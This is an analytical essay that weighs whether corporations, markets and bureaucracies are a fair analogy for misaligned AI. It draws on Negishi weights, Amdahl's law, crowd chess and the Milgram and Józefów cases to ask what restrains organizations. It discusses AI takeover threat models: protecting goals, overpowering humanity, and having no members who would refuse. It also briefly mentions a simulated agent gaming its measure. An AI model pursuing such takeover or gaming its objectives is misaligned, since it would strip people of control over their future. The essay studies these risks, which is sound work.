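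The proof is short when people are only trading goods that already exist. Suppose some other way of dividing the goods would make one person better off and nobody worse off. The person who gains couldn't have afforded the better bundle at market prices, or they would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as they had to spend, since otherwise they could have bought it and used the leftover money to get something even better. Together, the new bundles therefore cost more than everyone's combined wealth, which equals the market value of all the goods. So the alternative would require more goods than exist.

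Pareto efficiency is a weak standard. If one person owns everything and everyone else has nothing, the outcome is efficient, because helping the others would make the owner worse off. Under standard assumptions about people's preferences, a market behaves as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of everyone's utility, where utility is a number for how well off a person is by their own judgment. The weights indicate which of the many efficient outcomes the market reaches. The economist Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that a person's weight is one divided by the utility they would get from an extra dollar. An extra dollar usually adds less utility for rich people, so they generally get larger weights.

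The weights are simplest when utility is the logarithm of what a person consumes. An extra dollar is then worth one divided by the person's wealth, so the person's weight is exactly their wealth. Suppose two people have this same utility function, one has 90% of the wealth, and there are 100 units of goods. If the richer person gets *x* units, the market acts as if it were maximizing

0.9 ln(*x*) + 0.1 ln(100 − *x*).

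This is highest where 0.9/*x* equals 0.1/(100 − *x*), which gives *x* = 90. The richer person gets 90 units and the poorer person gets 10, in proportion to what they can pay. If there are several kinds of goods and both people have the same tastes, they split each kind in the same proportion. If their utilities counted equally, the total would be highest with 50 units each. At the market outcome, one more unit would do the poorer person nine times as much good as it would do the richer person, but the poorer person's utility counts for only a ninth as much.

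A market therefore fits the definition of an optimizer, since it pushes the world toward outcomes that rank high by this measure. It is an unusual misaligned optimizer because the measure consists entirely of things that people want, which makes it much closer to human values than a count of paperclips would be. It is still misaligned because the measure gives people the wrong weights, and someone with no money and nothing to sell gets no weight at all.

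This result is easy to overinterpret, because under the same assumptions every Pareto efficient outcome maximizes some weighted sum of utilities. The weights also depend on prices, which determine what people's houses, shares and skills are worth, so nobody can write down the weighted sum in advance and then check whether the market maximizes it.

The weights also change over time. Blume and Easley describe conditions under which investors with mistaken beliefs eventually lose nearly all their wealth to investors with correct ones. People must be able to trade on every possible outcome, and they must all be equally patient. Differences in patience also affect who keeps their wealth, but differences in attitude to risk don't. Such a market would give more and more weight to patient people who predict well. But when people can't trade on every outcome, overconfident investors can bid up the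 price of an asset so far that sensible investors spend more now and save less. The sensible investors can then eventually lose wealth to the overconfident ones.

Unlike the AI in the catastrophe argument, a market doesn't protect its goal. If a government taxes the person with 90% of the wealth and gives the money to the other person, the weights change and prices adjust. The person paying the tax may hire lobbyists to defend their interests, but the argument about instrumental goals applies much better to people and companies than to the market as a whole.

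### What bureaucracies pursue

In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Max Weber described a bureaucracy as salaried officials who follow written rules, each with a fixed area of responsibility and a superior to report to. Its great advantage is predictability, since two officials with the same file should reach the same decision. On this account, the goals come from outside the bureaucracy, from whoever makes the rules. Weber remarked that an enemy who occupies a country can keep its civil service running by replacing only the people at the top. A tax office works about as well for a tyrant as for a parliament, which resembles Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any goal.

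In a 1971 book, the American economist William Niskanen assumed that the head of a government bureau wants the largest possible budget, since pay, prestige and influence tend to come with it. In his model, the bureau also knows much better than the legislature what its services cost, and it can offer them as a package that the legislature must accept or reject as a whole.

Suppose a safety inspector costs $60,000 a year. The legislature values the first inspector at $95,000, the second at $85,000, and each further one at $10,000 less than the one before. It would do best to hire four, because the fifth is worth only $55,000. But eight inspectors are worth $480,000 in total, which is what they cost. A bureau that can make the legislature choose between eight inspectors and none will get eight, and the public will gain nothing overall from having inspectors. In simple cases like this one, a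 bureau ends up twice as big as it should be.

The weak point in Niskanen's theory is its assumption that officials want the largest possible budget. A civil servant's pay often depends much more on rank and years of service than on the size of the budget, and many officials would prefer a quiet life to a bigger department. Niskanen later revised the theory so that officials pursue the money left over after they have met their obligations, which they can spend as they like. Jensen and Meckling would expect similar behavior from managers. Officials with this goal also have less reason to expand their bureau without limit.

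Bureaucracies can go wrong even when officials have no ambitions. Simon thought of large organizations as a way to cope with problems too complicated for any one person. They replace a vague overall goal with concrete, measurable subgoals and assign these to specialists. This works as long as meeting the subgoals also serves the overall goal. But an agency under pressure to raise a number will find ways to raise it that achieve nothing else. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

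If Milwaukee had rewarded its recreation staff for hours of supervised play, they could easily have raised their hours by staffing playgrounds on winter evenings when no children came. That would have done little harm, but the harm was enormous when officials in China's Great Leap Forward reported harvests that didn't exist.

The recreation staff would be doing the same thing as the simulated agent with the bucket over its head. But the bureaucracy has one advantage, because its staff would know that the city didn't want an empty playground, and one of them might say so.

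### Whether coherence separates AI from institutions

So far, institutions look goal-directed in the weak sense but fall well short of maximizing anything. Yudkowsky uses this to argue against comparing them with AI. Arbital states the point in terms of coherence theorems, results in decision theory showing that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as though it were maximizing expected utility, while one whose preferences don't meet them can end up worse off by its own standards.

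One of the conditions is that preferences must not be circular. A board that decides by majority vote can violate this condition even if each director's own preferences satisfy it. Suppose Director A ranks three projects in the order factory, warehouse, laboratory. Director B's order is warehouse, laboratory, factory, and Director C's is laboratory, factory, warehouse. By two votes to one, the board prefers the factory to the warehouse, the warehouse to the laboratory, and the laboratory to the factory. A consultant who charged a fee for each change of plan could lead the board through all three projects and back to the first, collecting three fees.

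According to Arbital, neither corporations nor the people in them meet the conditions of these theorems. Executives pass up profits because they fear personal legal liability, or they get lazy in the face of competition. Directors and employees won't do everything possible to keep the company alive, and they won't defend its utility function because it doesn't have one. A machine that maximized expected utility would have none of these weaknesses.

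Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI safety, similarly said that organizations share the limitations of the humans in them and aren't particularly rational in the cognitive scientist's sense. He is quoted in the LessWrong post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*. The post cites economists' routine modeling of organizations as having preference functions as evidence that organizations are intelligent. This is weak evidence, because economists model nearly everything that way, and Simon argued that no market data require such a model.

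Yudkowsky is right about corporations, but a critic can reply that AI systems may not meet the conditions either. A language model can give different answers when the same question is reworded, which suggests that it doesn't have one consistent set of preferences. The theorems show that somebody offering the right series of trades could exploit an incoherent agent. They don't show that the agent will become coherent, and it has a reason to do so only if somebody is likely to exploit it. A real board would dismiss the consultant after the second fee, and it could keep its circular preferences as long as nobody else tried the same trick.

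A defender might answer that more capable systems will meet more such situations and will be better at noticing their losses. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about how AI will develop and doesn't follow from the theorems. The defender also has to decide how much coherence the danger requires. If only a true maximizer of expected utility would be dangerous, the catastrophe argument applies to no system anyone has built. If much less coherence is enough, corporations and states may well qualify, and their failure to meet the theorems' conditions can't explain why people have been safe from them. The defender's best option is probably to claim that AI systems will also be incoherent, but much less so than a company whose directors disagree about what to build.

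## How much smarter and faster than a person an organization is

An obvious reply to the corporate version is that corporations aren't superintelligent. On this view, they haven't taken over because they are below the capability threshold, which also makes them a poor guide to systems above it. Whether this reply works depends on what organizations are good and bad at.

*Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group, summarizes the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it improves when minds are added or better organized. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

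Of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, organizations come closest to the collective one. But he reserved the term for systems that vastly outperform anything in existence across many very general fields, so no present company qualifies. According to AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI risk to newcomers, companies can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But it says that no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

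Bostrom also thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. Even if a company isn't capable of superhuman thought, it might build a machine that is, and several companies are trying to.

### Dividing the work

Companies outperform individuals partly through specialization. According to Arbital, the best airliner Boeing can design is probably far better than the best one any single Boeing engineer could design. Nobody knows enough about engines, wings and electronics to do all the work well. But each part of the design is only about as good as the people working on it can make it, so specialization lets a company do well in more fields than any person could, without making it much better in any one field than its specialists in that field.

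Companies can also have many people do similar work at the same time. A thousand accountants can prepare about a thousand times as many tax returns as one. This increases throughput, the amount of work finished in a given period, but doesn't reduce latency, the time each piece of work takes. A passport office might issue 10,000 passports a day and still take six weeks to process each application. Large organizations tend to have superhuman throughput but worse latency than a person working alone, because each file sits in queues for most of that time.

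An organization can seem to react quickly when only one employee is reacting. *Superintelligence 5* uses the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, the American retailer. An employee can try to stop the thief as fast as any other person could, but Target as an organization may have taken months or years to work out the procedures and incentives that put the employee there.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit on how much faster a job gets when more workers share it. If a fraction *p* of the job can be split evenly among *n* workers, they finish it

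1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

times as fast as one worker. Suppose a product takes one person 100 days to design, and 90 of those days consist of work that others could share. Ten people need 10 days for the part they can't split and 9 for the rest, so they finish in 19 days. A hundred people need 10.9 days. A million people would still need just over 10, so the company can never get the design done more than ten times as fast.

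A person who thought a thousand times faster would finish the whole design in a tenth of a day, because the speedup would apply to every part of it. This is the main reason to treat speed and number of people as different advantages. Amdahl's law also overstates how much companies gain from adding people, because it ignores the time people spend explaining things to each other. The physicists Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West found that profit per employee shrinks as the number of employees grows, based on data from more than 23,000 publicly traded companies.

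### Picking the best of many ideas

Some work, such as writing a company's strategy, can't be divided among people. But the company can ask a hundred people to each write a strategy and use the best one. A simple model shows how much this helps.

Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. If two people each have an idea, their scores will differ by 22.6 points on average. The better idea is half that distance above the pair's midpoint, so it scores about 111 on average.

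For larger groups, the calculation requires a computer. Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, works out how many standard deviations above the mean the best of *n* ideas will be on average. For a hundred people it is 2.51, so with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, their best idea scores about 150. The table also gives results for groups whose members think somewhat alike, with a correlation of 0.5 between the quality of any two people's ideas.

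| People | Expected best, independent ideas | Expected best, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 108 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 |
| 10 billion | 229 | 191 |

A thousand people with independent ideas are clearly superhuman. One person would have an idea that scores 165 or more only about once in 1,700 tries. The group is also more consistent. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* implies that the group's best idea has a standard deviation of about 7 points, compared with 20 for one person's idea.

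But returns diminish quickly. The first hundred people add 50 points to what one person could do, and the next nine hundred add only 15. If a mind's ordinary idea scored 200, a company would need about 2.4 million people to have an even chance of one idea that good.

Assuming that ideas are independent also overstates the group's advantage, since colleagues tend to have similar training and read the same reports. With a correlation of 0.5, half the variance in quality comes from factors the whole group shares. If the group has a false belief about its customers, everyone's idea is worse, and asking more people doesn't help. The company can select only for the part that differs between people, which has a standard deviation of 14.1 instead of 20. For a thousand people, 14.1 times 3.24 is about 46, so their best idea averages 146, no better than the best from 56 people with independent ideas.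 *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) gives a general way to get results for correlated groups from those for independent ones.

The model also assumes the company can tell which idea is best. If a manager rates a thousand independent ideas, and the ratings correlate at 0.5 with the ideas' true quality, the top-rated idea will average only about 132, which is what a perfect judge could get from twelve people.

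Judging an idea is often easier than coming up with it, but it can still be hard or expensive. A company can test a rocket design by launching the rocket, which is expensive, or by studying the drawings, which takes much of the skill needed to design a good rocket. Experts can also fail to recognize a good idea. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake, but the move turned out to be crucial to winning the game. If an employee of a Go-playing company had suggested it, the company's experts would probably have turned it down.

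### Kasparov against the world

A 1999 chess game directly tested a crowd against one very strong mind. The world champion, Garry Kasparov, played online against the World Team, which anyone could join. Microsoft (1999), the host, counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries. The team had 24 hours to vote on a reply to each of Kasparov's moves, and it played the reply with the most votes. Four teenage experts recommended moves. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, when 51% of the team voted to resign.

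The game was much closer than that suggests. According to Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, Kasparov often couldn't tell who was winning, and the balance swung decisively only after move 51. Kasparov also had an advantage because he could read much of the team's debate about its next move. An earlier World Team with a different way of coordinating had lost badly to Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion.

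Nielsen gives much of the credit to Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old who was one of the four experts. Krush collected the best analysis from the team's forum and from other strong players, and published it as a tree of possible moves and replies. From move 10 to move 50, the team always played the move she recommended. On move 51, the most analyzed move narrowly lost the vote to a much less analyzed one, and an anonymous forum user claimed to have rigged the ballot.

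Nielsen concludes that large groups can solve creative problems far too hard for any one member. One strong player disagreed in the comments, arguing that Kasparov was really playing against a few experts, and that the tens of thousands of voters mattered only because they mostly followed good advice. The slow pace also helped the team by removing much of Kasparov's advantage in calculating quickly at the board. Both readings fit the model above, since the crowd supplied some good ideas but needed someone capable of recognizing them.

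Crowds have since had mixed results. Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, beat a crowd of about 70,000 players in 2024 (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*). In 2025, about 143,000 players held Magnus Carlsen to a draw in a game that lasted six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). Carlsen praised the crowd for very sound chess but thought it had perhaps avoided the most enterprising options (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). A well-organized crowd can therefore roughly match the best player in the world. A free chess program on a phone could have beaten Carlsen while taking seconds over each move.

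Groups have a clearer advantage over ordinary individuals. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists experiments in which groups did better at guessing weights, finding their way through mazes and solving logic problems. In a 1932 study of groups of four, members often caught each other's mistakes. But in a 1952 study using a version of twenty questions, groups of four did no better than pairs. These experiments are evidence that cooperation helps, but the groups were much too small to show whether the benefit keeps growing at the size of a corporation.

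A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used several lists of important advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so total progress stayed roughly the same. The commenter blamed poor organization, since scientists can't read or even notice most of what others discover. Another commenter, who worked on graphene, thought that the easy discoveries had already been made. The first graphene experiments were fairly simple, but within a few years a publishable one was extremely difficult. The second explanation seems to be at least part of the reason, and it would apply to artificial scientists too.

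### Yudkowsky's comparison of abilities

In a list on Arbital, Yudkowsky says that corporations have general intelligence, understand the wider world and can work out how to deceive others, because they consist of people. They greatly outperform individuals on work that many people can share. On other work, they range from worse than an ordinary person to about as good as a very able one. For example, Microsoft could have entered its strongest Go player in a match against the world champion in 2010, but that person would have lost.

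Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like airplane design, and that companies are often worse at it than their smartest employee. Of the points on the list, this one is the most useful to defenders of the catastrophe argument, because taking control of the future against opposition would presumably require good strategy, and strategy is where organizations gain least from their size. But an organization might not need to outwit anybody to do enormous damage.

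Arbital also compares corporations with two demanding standards. A system is epistemically efficient relative to people if they can't predictably improve on its estimates. The share prices of large companies come close to this, but the companies' own forecasts don't. A system is instrumentally efficient if people can't find a better way to achieve its goals than the one it chose. A comment on the AI Impacts page points out that a company's share price commonly jumps when the company fires a chief executive or abandons some other mistake. Many investors may have recognized the mistake for years but had no way to profit by correcting it.

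When a strong chess program makes a move that looks bad, even a grandmaster should usually assume that the move is good. Corporations are not this reliable, but neither is any AI system in the world at large, and an AI system could presumably overpower humanity while making some mistakes that people could spot. Corporations' failure to meet these standards shows that they have limits, but not that they are below the capability threshold.

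Yudkowsky rejects the comparison because of the differences in the rest of the list, such as speed and copying. A corporation has no basic speed advantage over its staff. To think harder, it has to hire more people and have them talk to each other, while an AI could use more computing power to run one larger mind. An AI's copies could also cooperate perfectly.

### Whether organizations improve themselves

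Yudkowsky thinks corporations are bad at improving their own intelligence, and not only because they can't redesign their employees' brains. Attempts at reform tend to produce more bureaucracy, and very few corporations have even set up internal prediction markets, where employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. He suspects the results would embarrass overconfident managers.

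Bostrom was also pessimistic, estimating that all the effort people put into making networks and organizations more efficient raises humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year (quoted by Pollock in notes on *Superintelligence*). At 2% a year, capacity takes 35 years to double. Organizations also have to keep reforming as the world changes, just to avoid getting worse.

Sebastian Benthall, an information scientist, has argued that organizations improve their own intelligence. On this view, an organization includes its computers as well as its people, so the size of a human skull doesn't limit its intelligence. It can raise money, buy more computing power, hire analysts and pay for AI research. Benthall also thinks organizations should be judged only on skills relevant to their goals, so being bad at composing music shouldn't count against them.

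Organizations may have plenty of room to improve. MacIver (2018), in *How to build a superintelligence*, argues that groups of people are already superintelligences, but that people have spent little time deliberately designing them. Benthall is right that buying computers is a kind of self-improvement, but for most of the history of computing it made companies better at calculation and record keeping without making them much better at strategy.

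Benthall has also questioned whether self-improvement would be explosive. Bostrom's model of it is

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*,

where *I* is a system's intelligence, *O* is the effort going into improving it and *R* is how strongly it resists improvement. If a smarter system puts in proportionally more effort and *R* stays the same, growth is exponential. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that *R* might rise too, because a system will find the easy improvements first. If *R* rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear. A system that starts at 100 and gains 10 in its first year would reach 400 in about 15 years with exponential growth, but would need 30 years with linear growth.

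To show why *R* might rise, Benthall considers prediction, which is part of nearly any intelligent activity. A program can make its calculations more accurate, but only until they are exact. It can find faster algorithms, but its hardware limits how fast they run. Any good reason to change its initial assumptions has to come from data. To keep getting better at prediction, it therefore has to get more hardware and better data from the outside world.

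Benthall admits that this isn't decisive. The limits on a program's accuracy and speed might be far above human level, and linear growth could also be very fast. But the argument fits well with Benthall's claim about organizations, because companies are good at getting hardware and data. A program backed by a rich company would have much less of the problem Benthall describes than a program on its own.

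### Which limits AI has already escaped

AI systems have most clearly escaped the limit on speed. According to Bostrom's figures, cited in *Superintelligence 5*, digital components run about ten million times faster than neurons and can communicate about two million times faster. AI systems aren't ten million times faster than people at useful work, since they may need a huge number of steps to do what a person does in a few. But a language model can draft a long document in under a minute, which no company can do however many writers it employs.

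AI systems also partly avoid the limit on hiring, because a developer with enough computing power can start another copy of a trained model. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output for each human day. Jungco is more cautious about what the number means, and Amdahl's law supports that caution. If agents did three quarters of the work on a project instantly and people did the rest at the usual speed, the project would go only four times as fast.

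Teams of AI agents still face much the same coordination problems as companies. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. On financial analysis that the agents could divide up, the best kind of team did 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. The comparison put teams at a little disadvantage, because each team had to share the computing budget of one agent.

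Adding copies may also help less than adding people, because copies are likely to think alike. In the model of picking the best idea, the best from a thousand copies whose ideas had a correlation of 0.9 would average only about 120, well below the best from a thousand people with a correlation of 0.5. But the software's developer could improve every copy at once by releasing a new version whose ideas averaged 150, and no company can do anything like this with its employees.

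AI systems have also begun to escape the limit on self-improvement, because they now help with the research that leads to new versions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's system can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, a company of people and AI is improving itself, which makes it harder to use companies as the safe half of the comparison with AI.

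## Human members as a restraint on organizations

Another possible reason corporations have not destroyed humanity is that they consist of people. In Yudkowsky's version of this argument, on Arbital, even tobacco companies, which have sometimes treated the outside world as a psychopath would, are staffed entirely by humans who might balk at being turned into paperclips. A machine designed to maximize paperclips would not depend on human employees who could object.

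Members could restrain an organization in three ways. They want to stay alive, so the organization is unlikely to adopt a goal that would kill them. They can refuse orders, strike or resign. They can also leak secrets, or refuse to commit a crime because a court might punish them personally. The wish to stay alive protects outsiders only from dangers that also threaten members, but a refusal or a leak could protect anybody if some member cares enough to act.

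### Goals that would kill the members

Yudkowsky admits that a board of directors might conceivably end up pressing a button that turned everything, including the directors, into paperclips. Boards do sometimes make decisions that most of their directors oppose. But this decision would go against the personal interests of every executive, employee and shareholder, and companies rarely act in such a unified way against everyone in them.

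Human members make organizations different from the AI in the catastrophe argument, whose goals are supposed to lead to a future about as bad as an empty universe. Even a company that pursues only money has shareholders who want to be alive to spend it. Even Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and tried to acquire weapons of mass destruction, had a leader who taught that his followers would survive the end of the world, which he preached was near.

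People who want to live may still accept a risk of dying, and states have had no trouble finding staff for their nuclear arsenals. The wish to live also does little to stop humanity from permanently losing control of its future. If one government permanently took over the world, its officials would still be alive and probably comfortable.

### What the staff know

Alexander's Facebook example in Slate Star Codex illustrates that a company doesn't necessarily act on what its staff know about its users. Suppose an engineer tests two versions of a news feed, one that keeps people on the site for three more minutes a day and one that leads more of them to meet their friends. The engineer may be sure that the second is better for users, but the company sells advertising and the team's target is minutes. If the engineer objects, a colleague can release the first version. Staff are unlikely to strike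 or call a journalist, because nobody has broken a law or received an order that feels like an atrocity.

Employees' values have some effect on what a company does. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the program with other contractors.

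### Secrets and personal risk

Yudkowsky's other example is a corporation that assassinates a rival's chief executive. The people who took the greatest legal risks would not get all of the benefit. Suppose the killing is worth $100 million to the company and the executive who arranges it owns 0.1% of the shares. The executive gains $100,000 and risks life in prison. Jensen and Meckling worried that managers who own little of a company will not work hard enough for its owners. Here, the same small stake protects the public because it gives managers less reason to commit crimes for the company.

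Large plots are also hard to keep secret. If each person who knows a secret has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, ten people will keep it for the year 99% of the time, but a thousand people will keep it only 37% of the time.

Both restraints depend on people outside the organization. A leak works only if someone who hears it can act on it. Courts can punish an executive for murder, but not for selling a harmful product that is legal, and a state can make its own conduct legal. The self-interest that deters the executive can also deter a whistleblower, who may lose a career while strangers benefit. Tobacco companies kept much of their research on smoking secret for decades, although many employees must have known about it.

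### Milgram's obedience experiments

Refusal could protect outsiders even from legal harms if people reliably refused. Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, tested how long people would keep obeying orders to hurt someone. He recruited 40 men from around New Haven, including postal clerks, teachers and engineers, for what they thought was a study of memory at Yale. Each man had to teach word pairs to a "learner" in the next room, who was really an accountant working for Milgram. For every wrong answer, the man was told to give a stronger electric shock, using 30 switches that ranged from 15 to 450 volts.

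The shocks were fake. The learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and again at 315 volts, then fell silent and stopped responding. When a participant hesitated, the experimenter used four set phrases in order, ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the participant still refused, the session ended.

Of the 40 men in Milgram's experiment, 26 continued to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300 volts. Milgram had asked 14 psychology students to predict the result, and on average they expected 1.2% of people to continue to 450 volts. Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered. They had little to lose by stopping, since Milgram had told them that they could keep their $4.50 whatever happened, whereas an employee who refuses an order may lose a salary.

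Milgram went on to run many variations. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 of them, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% continued to the end. The rate varied enormously with the setup:

| Setup | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner protests audibly from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Participant reads the questions and someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
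| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and tells the participant to carry on | 9 of 40 |
| Learner is the participant's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the level of each shock | 1 of 40 |

Hardly anyone gave the strongest shock when they could choose for themselves, so most of these people evidently did not want to hurt the learner. But organizations tend to create the conditions in which people obeyed. They give direct orders, divide up the work and keep most employees away from the people their work affects.

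The result with two rebellious colleagues is more encouraging because it suggests that refusal can spread, but it may not be reliable. Econlib (2017) quotes a later replication in which seeing one other person refuse had no apparent effect on how many participants obeyed.

### Whether the participants believed it

Critics have long suspected that many participants saw through the deception. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) re-examines an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. It reports that in 18 of 23 variations, people who fully believed they were hurting the learner gave weaker shocks on average than people who had doubts. The famous figures therefore probably overstate how many people would knowingly torture a stranger.

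One way around this problem is to use real shocks. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, Caspar (2021) reports testing about 800 volunteers in studies where the experimenter ordered them to give somebody real shocks. Only 27 disobeyed, and six of them did so for reasons other than sparing the victim. Disbelief can't explain this obedience, but the shocks were only mildly painful and the other person had agreed to receive them, so obeying was much easier to justify than in Milgram's laboratory.

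Other critics accept the behavior but dispute the explanation. Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous*, describes a theory called engaged followership, which holds that people do harm when they think it serves a grander cause, in this case science. If so, Milgram's participants acted more from loyalty than from automatic obedience. Outsiders can take little comfort from this, because most organizations can offer their members a cause.

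Recordings of the sessions complicate this theory. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's study of 136 tapes. Participants who continued to the final shock broke the rules of the supposed memory test in 48.4% of their shock sequences, often by reading out the next question while the learner was screaming. Those who eventually quit had broken the rules in 30.6% of sequences. Continuing the shocks while undermining the experiment is odd behavior for people devoted to science. The tapes can't show whether the obedient participants were committed, panicking or trying to get it over with.

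*Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) goes further and argues that Milgram constructed the lesson about blind obedience by adjusting the procedure until it produced high compliance and editing the well-known film of the experiments to play down resistance. Lönnqvist still accepts that the studies show that situations influence behavior. This is the important point for the reply that human members restrain organizations. That reply runs into trouble if an organization can arrange matters so that enough people go along, even if not everyone obeys blindly.

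### Reserve Police Battalion 101

The historian Christopher Browning studied a case with real victims, in which the men ordered to kill were explicitly offered the chance to refuse. Reserve Police Battalion 101 was a German unit of about 500 men, mostly middle-aged workers and clerks from Hamburg whom the army considered too old for the front. In July 1942, it received orders to round up the Jews of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland, send the young men to a labor camp and shoot everyone else.

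*One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) describes how the commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, announced the order with tears in his eyes. Trapp then offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. One man stepped forward, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve more men stepped forward. By nightfall the battalion had shot about 1,500 people, mostly women, children and the elderly.

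More men dropped out during the day. Some asked for guard duty, some hid among the trucks, and some started shooting but couldn't continue. In *Ordinary Men* (excerpted in 2024), Browning estimates that perhaps 10% of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers.

Fear of punishment doesn't explain why the rest went along. After the war, defendants often claimed that refusal would have meant a concentration camp or execution. But Browning writes that in 45 years and hundreds of trials, no defendant or lawyer documented a single case of such punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. One lieutenant in the battalion told his superiors he couldn't take part in shooting women and children, and they assigned him to escort the laborers instead. Careers probably mattered more. Two men who didn't shoot later explained that they had civilian careers to return to, so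 they didn't need to worry about promotion in the police.

Dividing the work made later killings easier. The battalion often cleared ghettos and loaded people onto trains to the Treblinka death camp, where others killed them out of sight. The policemen hardly felt they were taking part. This resembles Milgram's variation in which someone else gave the shocks. The division of work can't explain the killings at Józefów, though, where the men walked their victims into the forest one by one and shot them at point-blank range.

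Members of Reserve Police Battalion 101 faced personal liability too late for it to restrain them, because they could not have been tried while the state that gave the orders was still in power. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi Perpetrators*, a Polish court tried four members in 1948 for killing 78 Poles and sentenced two of them to death. Hamburg prosecutors put fourteen members on trial in 1967, and five received prison terms, which the courts later reduced.

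A police unit in a racist dictatorship at war is an extreme case, and few companies could get their staff to do anything like this. But the men had not volunteered for the task, and Browning found no sign that anyone had chosen them for cruelty. Most came from a social class that had largely opposed the Nazis. If human members reliably protected outsiders, some of that protection should have been visible at Józefów.

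### When one refusal is enough

The men who refused at Józefów didn't save the village, because the battalion could do without them. Even if 20% of 500 men refused, 400 would be left. When the shooting went too slowly, officers sent another company to join in.

The same rate of refusal would have a much larger effect on a plan that needed everyone's cooperation. Suppose ten people must all approve an action, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten approve is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. An organization therefore has reason to give several members a veto if it wants to prevent accidents, and to avoid giving anyone a veto if it wants to do harm.

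On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites, a position where one person's judgment could matter. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

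Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have recognized the mistake without him, so nobody knows whether he prevented a war. He was deciding what to report, not refusing an order to kill, though passing on the computer's warning would have been safer for his career. An officer on another shift might have reported something different. Petrov later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to follow orders, and that he was the only one with a civilian education.

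A nuclear war would probably have killed Petrov, his family and much of his country, whereas the policemen at Józefów could keep shooting without endangering themselves. Human members therefore make it unlikely that an organization will deliberately seek everyone's death, but outsiders can't count on those members to restrain it when only outsiders will suffer.

A defender of the catastrophe argument can add the premise that an AI system, unlike a company, doesn't have to include anyone who would die if its plan succeeded. The premise is plausible, and it helps to explain why no corporation has set out to exterminate humanity. It doesn't explain why no organization has taken permanent control of the world while keeping its own members alive.

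## Rivals, law and size as limits on organizations

A company that wanted permanent control of the world would have to overpower everyone outside it, including other companies and every government. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that a corporation has no clear way to do this because it has relatively few members, who only partly share one another's values and are hard to coordinate. This is their main reason for worrying less about corporations than about AI.

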